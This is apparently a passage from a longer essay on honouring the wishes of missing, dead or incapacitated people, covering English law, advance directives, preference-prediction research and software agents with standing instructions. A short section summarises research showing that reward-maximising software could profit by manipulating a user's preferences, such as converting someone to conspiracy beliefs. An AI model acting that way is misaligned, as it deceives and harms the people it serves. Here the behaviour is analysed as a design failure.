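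The *Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017* lets a court in England and Wales appoint a guardian to manage a missing person's property for up to four years, and renew the appointment. The person must have been missing for 90 days, unless a decision can't wait that long. She counts as missing if she is away from her home and usual activities and nobody knows her location precisely enough to contact her about her finances. A hostage whose location is known also counts as missing if her captors stop her making or communicating decisions.

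The guardian must act in the missing person's best interests. That includes considering any relevant wishes she has expressed, her beliefs and values, and the consequences of what the guardian proposes to do. But the Act doesn't require the guardian to decide as she would have, or to consider whether she might come back. A guardian who is fairly sure that Mara would have kept up her monthly gift therefore has a reason to continue it, but may still conclude that stopping it is better for her.

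Other provisions restrict the guardian further:

- A guardian can't make a will for the missing person.
- A guardian can make gifts from her property only if the court's order expressly authorises them, except for gifts that benefit her dependants.
- References in the Act to a guardian's actions include inaction.

If Mara's daughter depends on her, the guardian could help with university costs without special permission, but would need permission for a new gift to the river fund. Letting the old payments continue might also count as making a gift, though the Act doesn't mention standing instructions.

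Missing People's *A review to explore the low uptake of the Guardianship (Missing Persons)* (2025) counts only 13 successful applications under this law. Seven families answered the charity's survey, and it interviewed two relatives who hadn't applied, while a government office interviewed three guardians. These samples are too small to show how common each obstacle is, but most of the families who hadn't applied had never heard of the Act. One guardian's costs were between £9,000 and £10,000. The families' difficulties included bills and rent they had no power to deal with.

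The alternative is to ask the High Court to presume that the person has died. Under the *Presumption of Death Act 2013*, the court must make a declaration if it is satisfied that she is dead or that nobody has known her to be alive for at least seven years. Abbott's *What is the Presumption of Death Act 2013?* gives the standard of proof as the balance of probabilities, so a family with strong evidence of a drowning need not wait seven years. One participant in Missing People's review said this route was much cheaper and simpler, but the charity notes that others would not want to take it because it felt like giving up hope.

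The court must also fix a time of death, which can decide who inherits. Suppose Mara's aunt dies four years after Mara disappears, leaving her £20,000. If the court is satisfied that Mara drowned on the first night, she died before her aunt and the gift ordinarily fails. If the court knows only that nobody has heard from her for seven years, it must presume that she died at the end of the seventh year, so she counts as having outlived her aunt and her estate receives the money. Withers' *missing presumed dead* describes the same difficulty over legacies.

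A final declaration is effective for all purposes, including ending the missing person's marriage. If she turns out to be alive, the court can revoke it and may order the return of property, but usually only if somebody applies within five years of the declaration. Revoking it doesn't revive the marriage. These limits protect people who have rebuilt their lives assuming she was dead. A declaration can settle who owns Mara's house, but if she is alive in Lisbon, it doesn't change what she wants.

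### Reading legal rules as presumed conditions

People who make wills often forget to say what should happen if they divorce, if a beneficiary dies before them or if a charity closes. English law supplies an answer in each case, and we can read these answers as conditions that the law presumes people attach to their wishes. This is an interpretation, since the rules don't mention conditional desires and the judges and legislators who made them had other aims too.

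Under the amended Wills Act 1837, a gift to a spouse takes effect after a divorce as if the former spouse had died on the day the marriage ended, unless the will shows a contrary intention. On this reading, a man who leaves his house to his wife Anna wants her to have it on condition that they are still married, so the divorce cancels his wish. But if they separated fifteen years ago and never divorced, the gift stands, even though he may have stopped wanting her to have anything.

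A gift also usually lapses, or fails, when the recipient dies before the person who made the will. If Mara leaves her piano to a friend who dies first, the friend's heirs don't normally get it. This fits the idea that Mara wanted her friend to have the piano only if the friend was alive to play it. But when a parent leaves something to a child who dies first, the child's children normally take it. Here the law seems to presume that the parent wanted to provide for that child's branch of the family.

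Deciding what happens to a charitable gift often starts with asking what the donor wanted to achieve. If the river fund closes before Mara dies, a court may redirect her gift to a similar charity under the *cy-près* doctrine, provided she had a general charitable intention. If she wanted to help only that particular fund, the gift fails. Her executor faced the same problem when he had to work out whether she wanted the book finished or wanted to finish it herself. However, once a charity has received a gift outright, a court can normally redirect it after a later failure without finding any general intention. The aim of keeping charitable money in charitable use explains this rule better than the presumption about the donor does.

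The best evidence for reading a rule as a presumed condition is that the person can override it. Someone who wants her former husband to have the house can say so in her will, and she can give an agent authority that survives her incapacity. But she can't extend an ordinary agent's authority past her death just by writing that she wants it to continue, so that rule is better understood as one about who may act. Even a rule that people can override may have another basis. A gift to a friend who has died, for example, may have to lapse whatever the giver wanted, because the dead can't own property.

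In agency law, according to the American Law Institute, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to the action. If Mara's agent learnt that the river fund had begun campaigning for the dam, he should stop paying it, even though she had never told him what to do in that case.

### Margo and her directive

The dispute between Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser concerns a patient who is alive and content but once refused the treatment that would keep her alive. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, had described. She painted, listened to music and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and she struck Firlik as remarkably happy. Dworkin asks us to imagine that, before she became ill, she had signed a document refusing treatment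 for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin thinks the document should be followed. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes her life good as a whole. Margo's refusal expressed her critical interests. He also argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. Someone with severe dementia can no longer do this, so respecting her autonomy means respecting what she decided when she could. Dworkin accepts that people might find it unforgivable to let a happy woman die, but he insists that saving her would violate her autonomy.

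In her reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser doubts that most people think of their lives as a whole in the way Dworkin describes. She also points out that they may sign directives knowing little about what dementia is like. Margo can no longer learn that she was mistaken and revise hers. Dresser gives priority to the woman whose life now depends on the decision, and suggests that, on some theories of identity, severe dementia might even leave a different person from the one who signed. Taken literally, that suggestion implausibly implies that Margo has no claim on her own pension and that her children are no longer visiting their mother.

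Parfit's question narrows the dispute over Margo's refusal of treatment. She wrote it for a time when she expected to be unable to understand it. If she was thinking clearly, she can't have wanted it followed only if she still wanted it then, just as a wish about one's own funeral can't depend on lasting until the funeral. But she might have attached another condition. If she refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, the refusal no longer applies now that she is content. It still applies if she hated the idea of ending her life unable to recognise her children, even if she was cheerful. She could have signed the same document for either reason, and in surveys on directives, readers disagree about which to assume.

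Margo didn't obviously change her mind when she lost the wish, either. To change her mind about antibiotics, she would have to understand roughly what she had refused and come to prefer something else. If she can't, her refusal resembles the desires that Asker calls involuntarily lost. But Alzheimer's usually develops slowly, and in the early years a person may find that life with it is better than she feared. Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that many patients can still value things when they can no longer plan their lives. A patient like that who asks to be kept alive may be changing her mind, even if she would fail a legal test of capacity.

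Dworkin therefore seems right that Margo's refusal could still apply, but it doesn't follow that doctors should act on it. Following her directive would deprive a living woman of years she would enjoy, whereas no later Mara loses anything if her wish about her grave is followed. Dresser has the better case when nobody can show that Margo had considered the possibility of being content. Dworkin's case is much stronger if Margo had nursed her mother through a placid dementia and then written that she wanted no treatment even if she seemed as happy as her mother had.

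### How English courts test an old refusal

Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a patient's valid advance refusal that covers the treatment binds doctors as if she were refusing it now. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026) explains that she can lose this protection by withdrawing the refusal while she has capacity, or by doing something clearly inconsistent with its remaining her "fixed decision". The law also treats the refusal much as if it carried a presumed condition, since it doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she failed to anticipate some circumstance that would have affected her decision.

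The statute doesn't settle whether a person's behaviour after losing capacity counts against their advance decision. Ruck Keene explains that ignoring such behaviour would be a clear rule, but it could require doctors to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it. Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, called for the law to be clearer. Two years later, a judge had to decide the question.

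*Re PW* (Poole, 2021) concerns Mrs W, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease and a bleeding stomach tumour. In 2001 she had signed a refusal of blood "under any and all circumstances". When a doctor asked whether she would accept a transfusion to save her life, she agreed, if it was "clean blood". Half an hour later she refused, saying she had made her peace with Jehovah. Poole held that she lacked capacity, that her old refusal was no longer valid and that doctors should give her blood.

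Poole interpreted the statute as covering words as well as actions, whether they came before or after the loss of capacity. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Re PW [2021] EWCOP 52*, his grounds also included Mrs W's decision to give her children a power of attorney over her health and her request that a hospital remove a do-not-resuscitate notice. These are weaker evidence of a change of mind than they may appear. She had not given her children authority over life-sustaining treatment, as someone might if she had already made those decisions herself, and a Jehovah's Witness can want resuscitation without wanting blood. Her agreement to a transfusion is more direct evidence, but she withdrew it within the hour.

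In an earlier case, a patient known as E tried to rule out such arguments by writing that doctors should not treat contrary behaviour as a change of decision. The judge indicated that he would have held that instruction invalid. In England, a person can answer Parfit's question with a firm yes, but she can't make that answer binding regardless of what she does later. If the court has to decide for her, her answer is still evidence of what she wanted.

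A signed document may also misstate the person's wishes from the start. Kitzinger (2025) reports the case of a 90-year-old woman with dementia whose 2023 document refused any treatment that required going into hospital. Her daughter said that a nurse had filled in the form and that her mother, upset by the conversation, had signed it to make the nurse leave. In November 2025 the judge ruled the refusal invalid. By then the woman was eating a little better and had sung along to "Oh, Pretty Woman". The daughter's account was central, and she could have been mistaken, but nobody in court contested the analysis based on it.

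Sometimes a refusal of treatment carries a condition that the person never chose. A man with motor neurone disease, called XB in court, could communicate only by moving his eyes, so other people completed his refusal on a form from the internet. The form had a box marked "valid until", and one of the professionals wrote in a date without discussing it with him. The judge had to decide within days, before that date arrived, and found that XB had never meant his refusal to expire.

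### An order of checks

Someone who has to act for a person who can't answer can work through these steps:

1. Establish whether she is dead, missing or alive and unable to decide. If she is missing, prefer steps that she could undo on her return.
2. Find out who has authority. This may be an executor after a death, a guardian during an absence, or an attorney or the court during incapacity.
3. Find the latest wish that she expressed while she understood the decision, and ask who chose the words.
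4. If she stated no condition, start from the one the law presumes, if there is one, or otherwise from the one that most people in her position would have attached.
5. Look for evidence that she meant something else, such as a letter saying that her former husband should keep the house, and check whether the law still allows anyone to act on it.

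## How a software agent could sort a principal's preferences

Mara's friend began sorting her wishes because somebody rang to say she had died. Her bank's computers would have paid the river fund on the usual day anyway, since the standing instruction depended only on the date and her balance. A software agent is a program that acts for someone over many steps without asking about each one, for example by paying bills, booking appointments or answering messages. If Mara had used one, she might have left it dozens of standing instructions. Unless somebody reported her death, it would have kept following all of them, including those that no longer applied.

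Companies that hold people's accounts also depend on somebody to report a death. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025), which surveys these companies' rules, reports that Google acts on a valid request from a close relative or authorised representative. Apple opens some of a dead user's data to a contact the user chose in advance, if that contact has an access key and a death certificate. Microsoft requires a court order or subpoena. The researchers also created six accounts on two chatbots, ChatGPT and Replika, filled them with invented personal details, and a day later asked how the chatbots would verify that the user was dead. Replika's answers described no reliable method. ChatGPT's answers referred formal requests to the company, but indicated that anyone with access to the account could have its history deleted without proof of a death. This was a small preliminary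 test, and a chatbot's description of its own procedures may be wrong.

Silence alone is weak evidence. If Mara hasn't logged in for six weeks, she may be dead, in hospital, walking in the mountains or using a different service.

### Two designs for agents that outlast their owners

Two speculative designs from August 2026 start from this problem. Neither provides evidence from deployment, because the first has produced only drafts and simulations and the second is a fictional technical standard dated 2035.

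Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, imagine a person drafting an "agentic will", a set of instructions that a software agent would carry out with her money after others had confirmed her death. They have built a website where people can draft one. A language model interviews them about what the agent may say and to whom, what it may spend, whom it must not deal with, which memories it should keep, how long it should run and what should end it. The model follows up on contradictions, such as when someone forbids the agent to hold money but gives it duties that cost money. Participants can revise their answers over several weeks. They can also watch a rehearsal in which the agent handles scripted situations set after their death, such as an unforeseen request, and then rewrite any clause that failed.

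This brings out some of a wish's conditions as well as its content. If a participant decides that payments should end after ten years, or when a charity closes, she has limited when her wish applies. But the interview is about what people want to outlive them, so it begins with things they already want done after death. Mara gave her bank an instruction for everyday reasons, and her executor needs to know whether she gave it on the assumption that she would be alive. The interview's set topics don't include her reason for giving, though the program can ask about other subjects that come up.

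One participant's question shows why the reason for a preference matters. The participant regretted an old wrong and asked whether an agent that kept repaying people after the participant's death could "change what's waiting for me". Hu and Long point out that Christian doctrine fixes judgement at death, although purgatory and prayers for the dead leave some room for doubt. The wish depends on a condition that may well fail if the participant wants the repayments only because they might affect that judgement, but not if the participant wants the injured people to have the money. The drafted clause, to keep paying people back, could be identical in both cases.

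Hu and Long take more care to establish that the person is dead. Anyone who puts down a deposit may claim that she has died. Official records, witnesses she chose and continued silence all strengthen the claim, and others get more time to dispute it when the evidence is weak. If she gives an authenticated sign of life, the process stops and the claimant loses the deposit. Guardians can suspend the process if she is alive but incapacitated. Hu and Long accept that the system would still eventually declare some missing people dead by mistake.

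The other design, an imaginary standard in Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), covers who takes over an agent when its owner dies. Every agent must have a human owner or a responsible community, and an owner can name an heir. After proof of death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody claims it, a community of verified people votes on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

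The standard's commands cover the agent, its previous owner and its new one, but not what the previous owner wanted the agent to do or on what condition. Hu and Fangting list the survival of the owner's purpose as an open problem. Their design settles who has authority, but the heir, like Mara's executor, still has to guess at the previous owner's wishes.

Hu and Fangting developed the standard by inventing attacks on it. In one story, someone buys three false statements that a woman is dead, and her agents have a new owner a day before she finds out. In another, someone conceals a death so that the dead owner's agents keep earning for whoever holds the keys. The stories are fictional, but the motives are ordinary, which is a reason not to let a single report from someone who would benefit decide whether a principal is alive.

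### How well relatives and predictors do

When a principal has left no record of what she wanted, software might try to predict it. The most closely related research concerns patients who can no longer choose their own treatment. Doctors commonly ask a relative to decide as the patient would have, a standard known as substituted judgement.

The older baseline for how accurately relatives predict patients' preferences is a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites it for the finding that relatives' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls relatives no more reliable than chance. A coin toss is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so 68% is better than chance in that sense, though it may still be unimpressive. If 65% of patients want resuscitation, someone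 who always guesses "yes" will be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the patient.

Talking beforehand seems to help less than one would expect. *I Wish I Knew* reviews research in which relatives whom patients had formally appointed were not clearly more accurate than others. Earlier conversations about the end of life mainly made relatives less likely to say they didn't know. Mara's executor should remember this when a friend confidently tells him what she would have wanted.

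According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical alternative in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about imagined illnesses and use their answers to predict what a patient of similar age, education and religion would want. Critics objected that a prediction based on other people doesn't respect the patient's own reasons. To meet this objection, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a predictor that uses a language model further trained on material by or about the patient.

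Nobody has yet shown that this works for treatment decisions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) were still working on a prototype when they answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They drew encouragement from a study in which a language model predicted people's attitudes and values from interviews with them. The model scored about 85%, which they compared with how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks.

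In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used machine learning to predict whether each of 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a second used information that a hospital would probably hold, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate. The result is useful, but it concerns one medical decision and is only slightly above the usual estimates of relatives' accuracy.

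Predictions are hardest to check in the cases where people would most want to use them. Earp and colleagues note that a patient who dies can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may answer differently than she would have before her illness. They suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer and, where possible, on people shortly before they lose capacity. Researchers could test predictions about posthumous wishes in much the same way. They could ask living donors whether a monthly gift should continue after they die, withhold the answers, and see whether software or a close friend could infer them from the donors' letters and bank statements.

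None of these studies includes such a test. Starke and colleagues' models predict the content of a wish, such as whether someone would want resuscitation. Mara's executor already knows the content of her wish about the gift and is trying to find out what condition it depends on. A model's accuracy in predicting the content of wishes doesn't show how well it would predict their conditions.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) doubts that personalised predictors (P4s) are worth having. If a patient's digital records contain evidence of what she wanted, people can read that evidence directly, with more of its context. If they contain none, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. The first half of the argument overlooks that nobody may have time to read forty years of email. But it suggests a better use for the software,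 which is searching the records for evidence. A search that finds Mara's letter about leaving her previous charity would help her executor more than a prediction that she would probably have continued the gift.

Another way to avoid the difficulty is to predict a person's preferences while they can still correct the prediction. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could fill in a draft directive for the patient to approve or edit. Software could likewise draft a condition for each of Mara's standing instructions and ask her whether the conditions are right.

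### Choosing whose preferences count, and when

Even a perfect record of everything Mara ever wanted would not settle which of her preferences the software should follow. The usual mathematical model obscures this choice because it assumes a fixed reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the person likes it. The software then chooses actions that make the total reward as large as possible. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows the function to change. It uses *θ* for a person's state of mind, which includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences, and *R*<sub>θ</sub> for the scores she gives in that state. The software's actions may change *θ* later, so its designer has to decide which *θ* supplies the scores at each step.

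A software agent could score each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues apply this to the example of Bob, who doesn't want software to show him conspiracy theories and scores the first showing at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he scores every later showing at +100. Over three steps the total is 100, so the software gets its highest score by converting him.

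Another option is to score the whole future by what the person wanted at the start. That protects Bob if he begins as a sceptic, but if he begins as a believer, the software will keep him one and draw him back if he becomes sceptical. Carroll and colleagues also adapt Parfit's example of the boy who wanted to be a poet. In their version, Derek wants this above everything else but would hate the life once he had it. Software that follows his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though he scores every later step at −10.

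Parfit's test helps explain why both options fail. The first treats every desire as conditional on its own persistence, and the second treats none that way. Mara's desire to swim was conditional and her wish about the river was not, so neither rule could have handled both. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their model, which can't directly express what people want to happen to their own preferences. They suggest letting reward functions score the change from one set of preferences to another.

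Their examples all concern living people, but the options differ more sharply after a death. The first, like Hare's requirement, would leave the software with nothing to do about Mara's grave, while the second would have it arrange her swim. Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring everything by the person's final preferences. This seems better suited to an executor because it ignores wishes she had given up, but it still includes the swim if she wanted one until she died. While she is alive, it also rewards the software for changing what she will want at the end.

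Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find serious faults in all of them. The most cautious rule allows the software to act only if acting is at least as good as doing nothing, judged from every state of mind the person might reach. In many cases no action passes. The rule also requires a clear definition of doing nothing, which they admit can be hard to give. With standing instructions such as Mara's payments, either continuing or stopping could count as doing nothing, because continuing requires no new decision from anyone and stopping leaves the software with nothing to do.

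Later research suggests that a new answer doesn't always mean a new preference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up repeatedly. On average, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the comparison was hard. Some seemed to be simplifying how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. Models trained on people's choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher when those people's answers and apparent methods were unstable.

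Keswani and colleagues ask whether software should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. They think the answer depends on why the preference changed. Suppose Mara told her agent in March to stop the gift if she died, and in April to keep it going. An executor would ordinarily follow the April instruction. But if she gave it while hurrying through a form on her phone, it would have been better for the software to ask her again on another day.

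Preferences may also change because people act on them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research in which choosing something altered how much people wanted it, most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Mara might have signed up to the river fund to please a neighbour and come to care about the river through years of giving. The reason she stated when she signed up would then be a poor guide to what she wanted by the end.

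### A procedure for standing instructions

A program that holds someone's standing instructions could handle them in this order:

1. When she gives an instruction, record what she wants and the condition on which she wants it. Ask whether it should continue if she changes her mind, dies or loses capacity, and ask again from time to time.
2. Watch for signs of death or absence, such as missed check-ins or returned post. Try to reach her by more than one route, and look for confirmation from someone who has nothing to gain.
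3. Sort her instructions into those that death would cancel, frustrate, leave open or bring into force.
4. Find out who now has authority. Notice of a death ordinarily ends an agent's authority, so the program needs instructions from her executor even if her wish plainly still holds.
5. Compare the harm of wrongly stopping with the harm of wrongly continuing.
6. Prefer a step that somebody can undo, such as holding the money in a separate account.
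7. Hand the decision to a human being, with the evidence and the original wording.
8. Set a date on which the instruction ends unless a person with authority renews it.

The first step is the most useful, because a minute of Mara's time could have saved her executor months of inference. Hu and Long's rehearsal would be a good way to do it. Mara could have watched a simulation in which her gift continued for three years after her funeral, then said whether she had intended that.

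The seventh step has a drawback. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and Brod refused, which is why people can read *The Trial*. As Hu and Long remark, a faithful agent would have burned them. Anyone who is glad that Brod refused has some reason to want a person in charge, but Kafka might have preferred the agent. A person can notice that circumstances have changed in a way the principal didn't foresee, but he can also override a wish he fully understands.

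Van Kempen and colleagues propose something similar to the eighth step for dead people's data. Users would agree in advance to a period, such as five or ten years, after which the organisation would have to get a new agreement or delete the data. A gift could work similarly, with a much shorter period if nobody has confirmed whether the donor is alive.

### Mara's monthly gift in numbers

The fifth step is easier to follow with figures, which, like Mara, are invented. Suppose her executor has authority to continue the gift for a while and asks the software for a recommendation. He rates the harm of wrongly stopping at 10, because the fund would lose money that Mara wanted it to have, and the harm of wrongly continuing at 15, because the money would be gone and her daughter needs it. Let *p* be the chance that Mara's wish still holds.

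1. If the payments continue, they are a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 15(1 − *p*).
2. If they stop, that is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is 10*p*.
3. Continuing is better when 15(1 − *p*) is less than 10*p*, which means when *p* is greater than 15/25, or 0.6.

Suppose Mara is dead and the executor, before looking at her papers, puts *p* at 0.7. The payments should continue. He then finds a note in which she called the gift her way of feeling part of the valley. He thinks she was four times as likely to write this if her wish assumed that she would be alive as if it didn't. This divides the odds that the wish holds by four, from 7:3 to 7:12, which lowers *p* to 7/19, or about 0.37, so the payments should stop.

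Now suppose that she is only missing, with a 0.4 chance of being dead, and that a court has given the executor the necessary powers. If she is dead, the chance that her wish holds is still 0.37. If she is alive, the note doesn't count against the gift, and the executor puts the chance that she still wants it at 0.95. The overall chance is 0.4 × 0.37 + 0.6 × 0.95, or about 0.72, so the payments should continue.

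| Mara's situation | Chance the wish holds | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0.70 | 4.5 | 7.0 | Continue |
| Dead, and she left the note | 0.37 | 9.5 | 3.7 | Stop |
| Missing, and she left the note | 0.72 | 4.2 | 7.2 | Continue |

The note supports stopping the gift if she is dead, but not if she is merely out of touch. The longer she is absent, the more likely it is that she is dead, and the lower the overall figure. It reaches 0.6 when the chance that she is dead is also about 0.6, so the executor should stop paying before anyone is sure she is dead.

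A reversible step can be better than either choice. If he can hold each payment in a separate account, and the delay costs 3 whichever answer is right, holding the money has the lowest expected cost in all three rows. That advantage shrinks as the delay goes on; for example, a fund that needs the money to pay a warden may lose the warden.

### Where the figures could come from, and how they mislead

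While Mara was alive, the software could have asked her which mistake would be worse: the fund missing a year of gifts she wanted it to have, or the fund receiving a year of gifts she would rather have left to her daughter. After her death, her executor has to judge this, and the fund is the wrong body to ask.

A survey asking donors whether their gifts should outlast them could provide the starting figure of 0.7. The chance that a missing woman is dead could come from records of people who disappeared in similar circumstances. Research on how stable people's wishes are bears on the 0.95, though the best-known work concerns medical treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim estimating that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably. If the same were true of donors, the 0.95 would drop to 0.7 and the overall figure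 for a missing Mara to about 0.57, which is low enough to stop the gift. Patients facing serious illness may well be less settled in their wishes than people giving to a river fund, but the recommendation depends on how stable donors' wishes are, which nobody has measured.

The note's likelihood is the hardest figure to estimate. Researchers would need a collection of similar notes from people whose conditions they already knew. But the executor doesn't need an exact figure when he knows that Mara is dead. Any factor above about 1.6 would bring 0.7 below 0.6, so he could halve his estimate of four and still stop the payments.

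Other mistakes are harder to see in the arithmetic. If the executor had already read the note when he settled on 0.7, adjusting the figure for it counts it twice. If Mara both enjoyed giving and wanted to protect the river, she had two desires, and a single probability treats them as one. Even if a letter the fund presented is genuine, the fund may have withheld another that supported the opposite conclusion.

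The records may also represent some people much worse than others. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, medical records often contain little about what marginalised patients want. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust. Software trained on those records could misclassify distrust of hospitals as a wish about dying. Similarly, if a donor always gave in cash, her bank statements would wrongly suggest that she gave nothing.

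The calculation also makes no distinction between a loss and an obligation. If Mara had promised the money to the fund, the executor would have to ask what her promise required before comparing the losses that different mistakes would cause.

The calculation can also go wrong when it is repeated. If the software runs it every month with the same inputs, it will recommend the payment at 0.72 every month, possibly for years after Mara drowned. With each month of silence, the software has to raise its estimate of the chance that she is dead, and somebody has to review the gift by a fixed date even if the figure has barely changed.
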